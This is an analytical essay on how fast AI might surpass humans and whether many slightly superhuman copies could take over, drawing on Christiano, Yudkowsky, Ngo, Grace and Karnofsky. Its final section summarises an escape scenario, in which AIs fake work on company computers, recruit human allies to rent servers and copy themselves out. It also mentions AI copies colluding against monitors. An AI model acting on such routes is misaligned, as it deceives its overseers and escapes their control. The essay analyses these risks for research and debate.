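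Companies already copy AIs. Merging them is more speculative, because merged models still behave unpredictably when their skills conflict, and experiments with direct channels between AIs have not shown that they understand each other much better than they do through text.

The commenter adds that humans are probably "as stupid as they can be while still taking over the world". Evolution is slow, and civilization appeared very quickly by its standards, so the first species able to build a civilization would have done so soon after it became capable, with abilities only just above the minimum. In comments on a 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Beth Barnes suggests a version of this argument that needs no large gap between humans and chimpanzees. Humans may be the least intelligent species whose most capable members, in each generation, can keep culture growing. Once culture supports a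 large population, its most capable members are the best of millions instead of the best of a few hundred.

This is plausible, but starting a culture may be harder than sustaining one. In the simulations behind *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a species of solitary learners needed much more accurate copying to get started than a species that already learned socially. If humans had to meet that higher requirement, they could be well above the minimum for sustaining a civilization. Even if humans are right at the minimum, we still wouldn't know how far the range extends above them.

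*How Smart Are Humans?* accepts most of the reply. Even AIs equivalent to simulated humans could copy themselves, return to an earlier saved state, run faster and make commitments that others could trust. According to the paper, there is no plausible scenario in which unrestrained AIs don't end up with most of the power on Earth. So on this version of the argument, people might not stay in charge, but they would have more ways to restrain AIs whose advantage came from numbers and communication than AIs whose advantage came from overwhelming intelligence.

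### One great mind or many modest ones?

The commenter doubts that this distinction matters. If a group of AIs is collectively far smarter than any group of people, it should be hard to supervise or confine for the same reasons that one brilliant AI would be.

The author agrees about a large group that interacts freely for a long time, but points out that developers don't have to allow this. They could run many instances separately and still get useful work from them. They could also make sure each instance has acceptable goals before it meets the others, which is probably easier with a modest mind than an overwhelming one. And they could set the terms on which the AIs start to interact, much as a country's early institutions influence its later history. People might also stay involved for longer, and if the group's intelligence depends on memory, data and processor time, whoever controls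 those can slow it down.

The author seems right that these options exist and that a single great mind would offer fewer of them. People can read the messages that agents leave in a shared database, and nobody has a comparable record of what happens inside one model. But companies now have more to lose by using these options. The team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean succeeded because its members built on each other's results. A company that kept its instances apart would give up that kind of work, and its competitors might not.

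Separating AI instances is also less effective than it appears when they are copies of each other. In Anthropic's market experiment, agents without a private channel still matched each other's prices to the penny. Keeping AIs apart would make it hard for them to carry out a complicated joint plan, but they could still easily make the same choice in the same situation.

Another commenter objects that a big enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind, and says a genius running 10,000 times faster on 10,000 processors would be a god. If the work divided perfectly, that would be 100 million years of a genius's work every year. Work that has to happen in order would gain only from the speed, and physical experiments might not gain from either the speed or the extra processors. For proofs and software, though, the commenter could be close to right.

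### What evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a different reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human jump. Issa Rice's wiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* traces the argument to a blog post he wrote in 2018. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes it, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution favors whatever helps an individual leave descendants. A chimpanzee gains little by this standard from being slightly better at science, technology or passing on knowledge.
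2. So simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unmade for millions of years.
3. When circumstances changed and such abilities began to pay, they improved very fast, because the easy improvements were still available.
4. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so they will make the easy improvements as they go.
5. Usefulness should therefore rise without a comparable jump.

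A commenter illustrates this with a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually quickly. The physicist's progress looks like a sudden leap on a graph of ability in algebra, but not on a graph of ability in physics, which the physicist had been working on.

Christiano's alternative to a jump is still extremely fast. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, which doubles output in 23 years. In a 2021 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, he described a time when AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, the total would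 be

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months,

however many doublings there were. Something would have to interrupt the pattern before then, but it shows how a process without any sudden jump can still be over in a year. Christiano was also far from certain. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff, meaning an abrupt rise to very powerful AI, about a one-in-three chance.

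### Could developers overlook something too?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo argues that Christiano's argument is plausible but far from convincing. It assumes that evolution's failure to select for culture is what held chimpanzees back, and Ngo considers three possible explanations:

| Why chimpanzees lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
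| It is of little use without better general and social skills | 40% | AI could improve abruptly once those skills are good enough |
| Evolution didn't select for it directly | 45% | Developers who select for usefulness could avoid a jump |
| It is too complex to acquire without those skills | 15% | New abilities could arrive quickly once the skills they depend on are in place |

Only the second explanation favors Christiano, so by these figures the main explanation for the jump is slightly more likely than not to be one that doesn't depend on evolution's neglect. Ngo calls the figures very rough.

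Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners need some protection against lies. Both problems would have weakened selection for language, which supports the second explanation. But many animals help each other even when doing so harms them, probably because such behavior began among relatives, and language could have begun the same way. Ngo also finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

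For the first explanation, Ngo relies on the result that raising copying accuracy from 90% to 95% doubles how long a skill survives. A commenter replied that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so a species that slowly gets better at copying would gain skills one by one, and its culture as a whole might grow smoothly. Ngo conceded the point was a good one, but thought accuracy would matter more when some skills are prerequisites for others, as making string is for making nets.

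Ngo is even more doubtful that developers will find every simple improvement promptly, and puts the probability at 30%. For years, most AI researchers dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's models. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* gives the smaller example of the ReLU, a very simple component that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It appeared in a *Nature* paper in 2000, but AI researchers ignored it for about a decade, rediscovered it between 2009 and 2011, and were using it almost everywhere by 2015. Computers became much more powerful in the meantime. If a neglected idea works better with more computing power, finding it late produces a bigger jump than finding it early.

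Developers also can't always select for what they want, so they train models on easily measured tasks and hope the skills carry over to others. This is one explanation for why the models of 2026 can prove famous theorems but misjudge what matters in a research project. Similarly, evolution selected for individual survival rather than culture, and produced very little culture.

AI teamwork may be an example of such a jump. Most training rewards a model for what it does alone, much as evolution rewarded individual apes, and most AI teams have been poor at combining what their members know. In Anthropic's tests of this skill, groups of Mythos 5 did far better than groups of any other model. That looks more like a jump than a trend, but it is one test of one skill, and we can't tell from the score whether Anthropic had trained the model for it.

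Ngo's two main estimates were a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture and a 30% chance that developers will keep finding such changes in AI. A commenter multiplied them to give Christiano's argument a 15% chance of being right, assuming that it needs both claims and that they are independent. Ngo had still moved only a little towards expecting a jump, because he thought a reply to a reply to one piece of evidence shouldn't change anyone's overall view very much. Other commenters thought that simple, powerful changes to chimpanzees would make a jump more likely, not less, since they would suggest that similar changes to an AI exist too.

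### AIs start with our culture, but do they have their own?

A year later, in the debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo gave a reason to expect a smaller jump. He listed three main differences between humans and chimpanzees. Humans have bigger brains, they have small adaptations of attention and motivation that make them better at learning from others, and they grow up surrounded by culture. AIs train on human writing from the beginning, so Ngo expected no large gain later from giving them access to culture.

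This argument is persuasive about AIs absorbing human culture, but less so about their building a new one. An AI model begins with more human knowledge than any person could read, but what one instance learns on the job usually disappears unless somebody saves it, and developers control most of what passes from one generation of models to the next. AIs have therefore only just begun to accumulate a culture of their own. If a large gain remains, it could come from building that culture.

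*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that it would be much smaller than the human one. When people began to pass on what they learned, they stopped losing nearly everything at each death, which released a hidden resource perhaps a billion times larger than what evolution had been using. AI research has no such reserve. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each uses several times as much computing as the last. If the factor is four, all the earlier models together used

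1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

as much computing as the newest one. Reusing all of it perfectly would add only a third. The calculation covers training, however, and leaves out what millions of instances could learn while they work. Nobody knows how much of that experience would be new or useful.

Carl Shulman, commenting on the same debate, suggests that a second jump might also come from greater reliability. A mind that makes slightly fewer mistakes per step can complete much longer tasks, even without any new kind of ability. In his example, a job has 1,000 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about one such job in 23,000. At 99.9%, the worker finishes 37% of them. Shulman expects similar effects in programming, engineering, management and persuasion, and thinks that AIs could also develop forms of "super-culture" that don't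 work for humans.

### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

In a 2021 response to Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky attributes human success more to generality than to culture. Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping stone axes, carrying water and outwitting one another, but the resulting brain could also build a nuclear power plant once people had added some knowledge, with no new biology. He argues that because evolution adds a small number of genes at a time, a fairly small change to an ape-like brain must be able to open up a very wide range of skills at once. He sees no reason why a small change to an AI could not do the same.

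He also rejects the idea that a slightly worse version of a technology has a slightly smaller effect. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery and less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Nobody built a spacecraft that got a tenth of the way to the Moon and then sold a tenth as many tickets, so to speak. Self-improvement, he argues, is more like a nuclear chain reaction, in which everything depends on whether each neutron produces slightly more or slightly less than one successor. Starting with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations there would be:

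| Successors per neutron | Neutrons remaining |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | About 45 |
| 1.001 | About 22 billion |
| 1.002 | About 480 trillion |

The step from 0.999 to 1.001 happens only once, because it turns decline into growth. The step from 1.001 to 1.002 crosses no threshold, yet it multiplies the result by more than 20,000. These numbers aren't a forecast, since real reactors run out of fuel and real research runs into hard problems. But they show that the none-to-some argument can't rule out a huge second change merely on the grounds that we have already crossed the threshold.

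Yudkowsky concedes that progress should look at least somewhat different when people select for generality on purpose. But he objects that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then only has to explain away the exceptions. That is a fair criticism of Christiano's method, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's own argument. Although the human case shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects, it doesn't show that AI developers will meet such a change suddenly, after a long period in which their systems achieve little.

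Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming considerably before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. That is roughly what has happened in programming since. The record in mathematics is less helpful. Ngo predicted that AIs would become superhuman at proving theorems while still lacking general intelligence, and Yudkowsky said his view also allowed for an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe. Claude, working with Levent Alpoge, proved it in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported, which is consistent with both views.

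### Seven hundred points from perfect

Vinding's second argument is that people may already be close to the limits of what any mind can do. In chess, a beginner's rating is about 300, the highest any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3,600. Carlsen is therefore nearly 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfect play. This looks more like the opposite of a popular picture of intelligence, which puts a village idiot and Einstein close together, with a vast range above them for AI.

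However, a rating gap of 718 points gives the weaker player an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(718/400)) = 1.6%.

Vinding gives a similar figure of 1.5%. A draw counts as half a point, so this could mean three draws and no wins in 100 games. If we ignore draws, Carlsen's chance of winning an 11-game match against a perfect player would be about one in 150 million. A beginner would have a far smaller chance against Carlsen, but both the beginner and Carlsen would be practically certain to lose their matches. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* says the free program Stockfish would "destroy" Carlsen.

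So a player can be near the top of the scale and still be helpless against whoever is at the top. This weakens another of Vinding's reassurances, that AI will never be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. Vinding cites Hanson's point that goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. This seems right, but understanding a more capable mind offers limited protection against it, since a chess player can understand exactly how a program searches for moves and still lose every game to it.

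The chess example gives Vinding more support on how long the change would take. Computers needed more than forty years, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a human novice at chess to beating the world champion. If AI takes that long to master other skills, people will have plenty of warning. But AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in days, and Vinding acknowledges that chess doesn't represent every kind of task.

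### Speed, size and power

How fast AI improves, how far ahead of people it eventually gets, and how much power that lead gives it are separate issues, but people often use an argument about one to settle another.

Christiano's argument is a reason to think a sudden jump is less likely in any skill that developers can measure and are already trying to improve, and experience with coding assistants supports it. The argument is weaker for skills that developers measure badly or train only indirectly, which probably still include teamwork and the ability to build on what other instances have learned. It also doesn't support doubts that AI will transform the world, because it is about the speed of change, and the smooth path Christiano describes would itself be a sweeping change.

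The none-to-some argument is about the size of the jump. It shows that we can't forecast the next jump by assuming it will be as large as the one from apes to humans, since it could be smaller or larger. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* reaches a similar view. It suggests that humans won because of a qualitative divide and that another could separate us from AI, but it finds no reason to be 90% confident of this.

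Neither argument implies a low limit on an AI's power. An AI rated 700 points above the best human player would be close to us on the scale but would still win nearly every game. Even a much larger lead would gain it nothing in a skill that nobody competes over. The value of a modest lead depends on which contests AIs enter, how often they can repeat them and what people still control when they do.

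## Would many slightly superhuman AIs be enough, and what would hold them back?

In 2022, Katja Grace argued that a single AI somewhat more capable than any person would probably not change the world quickly. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. The argument runs roughly as follows:

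1. Bob has far more power over the world than Alice, although Alice is more intelligent.
2. Bob's power comes from discoveries that other people made and passed on, and from things like banks and instant messaging that help huge numbers of people coordinate.
3. Human-level intelligence achieves almost nothing without these. In Grace's words, it produces "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".
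4. Within one society, extra intelligence buys a slightly larger share of what everyone has built, as the small effect of IQ on income suggests.
5. So an AI twice as intelligent as any person would not have technology twice as good. It would have a larger share of the same technology.

Grace illustrates scale with the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years even though John von Neumann, an exceptionally able mathematician, worked on it. People who expect one slightly smarter mind to invent better weapons than a whole society are off by a factor of about 100,000.

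This is convincing about one AI working alone, but an AI doesn't start in Alice's position. Grace's best guess is that AIs will easily surpass people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating, which would put them in an even better position than their individual intelligence suggests. So Grace disputes the usual explanation for AI's advantage more than the advantage itself.

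### Rights, wages and trust

Even an AI with all of humanity's knowledge might lack a place in society. A person's power depends on whether they have a job, a vote, money and people who listen to them, and people may not give AIs any of these. Owners don't need to pay an AI to motivate it, so they would keep the proceeds of its work, and the AI would gain little power by being productive. Some knowledge is also hard to get from the internet. For example, a factory contains its designers' ideas, which even its owner may not have in writing.

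These obstacles matter mainly for AI takeover. If people direct the change, it matters little that the money goes to the AIs' owners, who can use it to change the world themselves. AIs could also gain influence through people who hold positions, since AIs can already out-argue champion debaters in text conversations. Grace imagines a future where AIs own nothing and can't vote, but are so persuasive that people might willingly hand them power.

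Grace also objects to comparing AIs with unaided people. An AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who used an image generator. A commenter on the essay replied that if the AI is the better partner, two AIs should beat an AI and a person. That depends on how often the person has to step in. Approving one plan a week causes little delay, but if a person has to approve every line of code, the job can go no faster than they can review it.

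Distrust can cancel out a small lead. Suppose an AI's work is worth 10% more than a person's, but there is a 1% chance it does damage worth 20 times the person's work. On average, the employer gets 1.10 − 0.20 = 0.90 times the value of the person's work. If the AI's work were worth twice as much as the person's, the same risk would be worth taking. So a slightly superhuman AI has to be trustworthy to be worth using in places where a vastly superhuman one might not.

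### How many copies could run?

The obvious reply to Grace is that there wouldn't be just one AI. Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could immediately run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second:

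10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years.

The computing power used to train the AI could run about 317 million copies of it, or roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, for a year. The copies could earn money to rent more computers.

Karnofsky was imagining an AI built around 2036. Current models cost about as much to run as he assumed, but far less to train. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a frontier model of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train and uses 1.3 trillion weights for each token. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a copy that writes 35 tokens per second needs

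2 × 1.3 trillion × 35 ≈ 9 × 10¹³ operations per second.

At that rate, the training computation would run about 450,000 copies for a year, one 700th of Karnofsky's figure. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 collection of such estimates, quotes a similar 300,000 parallel copies for GPT-4, although GPT-4 took much less computation to train.

The number of copies grows slowly because bigger models need more computing to run as well as to train. Nesov expects a 2028 model to use 15 times as much computing in training as the 2026 model, but also six times as many weights per token. By the same arithmetic, the computing used to train it would run only about 1.1 million copies for a year. Reaching Karnofsky's number by training bigger models would take about 700 times as much training text as the 2026 model used, and Nesov expects developers to run short of text from 2027.

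A company can run many more copies if it uses all its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. On paper, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, though chips that run language models might achieve only 5% to 30% of this. For the whole world, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how fast Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. At 35 tokens per second for each copy, these estimates imply:

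| Computing power | Model | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's imagined training run | Human-level AI | 317 million for a year |
| A training run of 2026 | Frontier model of 2026 | 450,000 for a year |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | Frontier model of 2026 | 2–11 million at once |
| All Blackwell chips, end of 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 14–570 million at once |

The last range is wide because long inputs slow the chips down. AI agents tend to work with long inputs, so the low end is more realistic for them.

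### From copies to workers

One copy of an AI doesn't necessarily do the work of one person. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* tried to convert tokens into workdays. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, that matches the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods and estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

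Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the figure covers only work that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million people. The same problem affects a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*). Fifty million copies may be possible within a few years, but it is much less certain that each would be as good as a Nobel Prize winner at most mental work, given how badly current models judge what matters in a research project.

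Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, 7 million digital workers would become 5 billion, about the world's working-age population, in a little over five years. But the growth may not last. According to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), annual spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if total spending more than doubled annually. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If the number of workers merely doubled each year, reaching 5 billion would take nine or ten years.

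### Does a crowd of copies make a society?

Even the low estimate of 400,000 digital workers is four times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. Grace accepts that the number of AIs matters, and thinks that AIs with a combined ability slightly above von Neumann's probably couldn't take over the world, but that AIs as capable together as a million modern civilizations probably could. The remaining disagreement is about how well the copies' abilities add up.

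Grace objected that the case for AI risk would also imply that corporations will destroy the world. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied very briefly that people "can't stack into superintelligent corps", and that we should worry about the goals of corporations if people could. A company of 10,000 people can do more work than one person, but it doesn't think 10,000 times better. Soares's reply works only if AIs combine better than employees do. So far, AI teams have combined well when a proof checker caught their mistakes and people had supplied a plan, and often badly without those aids.

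Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, argued that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it employs a small share of all people and those people only partly want the same things. AIs could far outnumber a corporation's employees, and copies may want the same things. If they do, a large population of AIs is more worrying than a large company, even if each AI is no better than a good employee.

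Jenner and Treutlein replied to Grace's point about slightly superhuman AI by arguing that developers will keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity. People will want these systems to cure every disease and to win elections against opponents who also have AI. This may be right, but it doesn't show that slightly superhuman AIs would be enough. In this argument, they are a stage on the way to something more dangerous, and the danger during that stage depends partly on how long it lasts.

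A reader of their reply pointed out that the ability needed for takeover also rises over time, because people learn to control AIs and can use some to watch others. A modern soldier could defeat many ancient warriors, but no soldier can conquer a modern country alone, because everyone else has modern weapons too. Jenner agreed to some extent but expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it. He also thought AIs would become likely to collude at some point. If they did, using some to watch others would protect people much less.

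### Work that thinking can't hurry

More minds, or faster ones, speed up only the parts of a project that consist of thinking. Suppose that developing a new battery takes ten years, including three years of physical tests that can't be sped up. If AIs do the other seven years of work ten times faster, the project takes 3 + 0.7 = 3.7 years, which is 2.7 times as fast. Even if AIs do that work instantly, the project still takes three years, which is only 3.3 times as fast.

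The general formula, for a share *s* of the time spent on testing and a speed-up of *k* for everything else, is 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*). It gives the following results:

| Share of time spent on testing | The rest is 10 times faster | The rest is instant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times as fast | No limit |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When testing takes up 80% of a project's time, making the thinkers ten times faster barely helps. But AIs could also reduce the amount of testing by choosing better designs or simulating some of the tests. In the battery example, halving the tests to a year and a half and making everything else ten times faster would finish the project in 2.2 years, or 4.5 times as fast. AIs could also run a hundred battery projects at once. Each would take as long as before, but together they would produce far more batteries, provided there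 were enough laboratories and people to run the tests. Large numbers of AIs are therefore better at increasing the total amount of research than at shortening any one project.

Soares's reply to Grace suggests a way around much of the testing. He wrote that ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells that build proteins from genetic instructions, show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". He apparently means that something enormously powerful is available to any mind clever enough to design it. Ribosomes do prove that such machines are possible, but evolution produced them through an immense amount of physical trial and error, so we can't tell from them how much testing a designer could skip. A mind only slightly better than ours could presumably skip less than a vastly superior one.

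The supply of chips physically limits AI research. The leading AI companies have only around 10,000 employees in total, so even a small part of a workforce of 7 million AIs could transform the field if AIs could do the research. But researchers test ideas about AI by training models, and the chips that run digital researchers can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training in 2025. If digital researchers used all of that half, none of it would be left for their experiments.

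Some tasks also leave little room for improvement, however fast anyone thinks. Grace gives the example of forks, which are already about as good as they can be. The weather is chaotic, so even an excellent forecaster can't predict it very far ahead. In contests, a small advantage can be valuable until the other side gets it too. If prosecutors and defense lawyers were both brilliant AIs, verdicts might be much the same as before. Grace guesses that AI has a lot of room to improve on human performance, though this isn't obvious. If the room turned out to be limited, Grace imagines a brief golden age of science, with extremely fast progress only in fields where thinking was the main constraint, which would exclude medicine.

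### Is AI a normal technology?

Even a working invention has little effect until people change how they live and work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this the central point of their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, people's first use of those products and the slow reorganization of work that follows. Each stage can happen only so fast, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

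They count even a technology as important as electricity as "normal." Electricity also shows why reorganization takes so long. Older factories had a large central engine that drove all the machines through belts. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, explained that electric power made a different kind of factory possible, but only if manufacturers were willing to redesign. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor gained much less than one that put a small motor in every machine.

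Narayanan and Kapoor also challenge the idea that AI can far surpass human ability. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2026 persuasion experiments make the second prediction look weaker but don't refute it, because giving part of a £1 bonus to charity is only very mildly against one's interests.

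Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that chatbots were already spreading much faster than earlier technologies. A doctor or lawyer can start using one today without waiting for an employer to rebuild anything. Estimates of how far AI has spread vary widely. In March 2026, the US Census Bureau found that about 17% of American firms used it, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. The figures probably differ mostly because nearly all of the firms in the Census Bureau's survey are small.

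A harder objection is that an AI as capable as an excellent manager could do much of the reorganizing itself, whereas people had to redesign factories for electric motors, train the workers and explain the plan to the owners. A company could also give the AI an existing job without redesigning anything, as it would with a new employee. Regulation, construction and changing customers' habits would still take time.

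The two groups later wrote a joint article and found that they agreed on more than their essays suggested. They accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until something like "strong AGI" arrived, meaning roughly an AI able to do whatever people can. They also agreed that such an AI would not be normal if it came soon and people put it to work. An AI that really was slightly superhuman would be close to that description, unlike the uneven models of 2026. The electricity comparison may therefore suit those models and still be a poor guide to what comes next.

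### Hundreds of theorems and little productivity

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Mowshowitz, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven of them. By the Xena Project's count, about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check.

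Mathematics has almost none of the obstacles in Grace's argument. The AI needed no legal rights, laboratory or job, and readers didn't have to trust it when a computer could check its proof. The copies barely needed to coordinate, because each could work on its own problem. Grace also anticipated why a small lead in mathematics could have large effects. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9, but all of humanity together can't solve a 10. The first AI to solve a 10 is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it surpasses all of humanity combined. This is an exception to the lesson of the Manhattan Project, because when a problem depends on one insight, adding people who can't have that insight doesn't help.

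The effects on the economy as a whole are much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP, the value of everything the country produces, by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom included. He called the signs that AI had made people more productive "debatable and not large". Epoch AI cites a much higher estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, that AI investment contributed about one percentage point of growth in the first three quarters of 2025. The estimates probably differ partly because much of the money buys imported equipment, which counts as investment but doesn't add to what America produces.

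The productivity figures are open to dispute. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, reports that American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has recently grown by roughly 2.5%. Some think AI is contributing to the faster growth. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that companies are starting to benefit from earlier investments in AI. Such investments typically follow a J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms reorganize and rises later.

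Others think the boom is largely an illusion. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that it disappears after adjusting for changes in hours worked or in how intensively firms use workers and equipment. Fortune (2026) reports that output per worker has risen but that total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses its labor and capital together, has grown little. Researchers at the Federal Reserve saw a similar pattern in the early years of the internet boom, and if the comparison holds, larger gains could still come. But CSIS says current data look nothing like that period.

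Even if AI had caused the entire rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.5%, the change would not be sweeping. Output per hour would double in about 28 years instead of 47, whereas the Industrial Revolution sped up growth more than a hundredfold by Hanson's estimates. But the productivity figures mostly reflect what earlier models did for companies that were still learning to use them. They are good evidence that AI can be brilliant at some kinds of thinking without quickly changing the economy, but weak evidence about the effects of an AI that could do most mental work better than anyone.

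### What would hold back a takeover?

Slow adoption gives only partial protection against takeover, because AIs that wanted power wouldn't need to wait for every factory to modernize. Cold Takes describes how they might avoid being switched off. They could persuade or pay human allies to rent servers in the allies' names. Or they could fake their activity on a company's computers, so that they seemed to be working for the company while preparing something else. Once they had a safe place to run, they could make money, design weapons and recruit more allies. Even if people allowed only a few human-level AIs to run, one that escaped could copy itself onto rented computers.

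Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would want to defeat humanity and would coordinate to do it, since the essay was about whether they could succeed. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Soldiers in most countries have enough weapons to overthrow the government, but coups often fail because each soldier has to guess whether the others will join in. Copies of one model might guess better, since each could use its own likely choice to predict what the others would do. But they would also tend to share any scruple or blind spot that made the attempt fail. Whether a model wants power therefore matters more than whether one person does, because the answer may be the same for millions of copies.

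So far, nobody can establish this reliably. In October 2026, METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misaligned goals. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or training in good behavior. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

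METR's reasoning is reassuring about the models of mid-2026 but not about slightly superhuman ones, which by definition would lack many of the weaknesses it relied on. The other obstacles would remain, including the need for chips, human allies and physical equipment. But companies are working hard to give AIs more chips and more access to the physical world, because that makes the AIs more useful.
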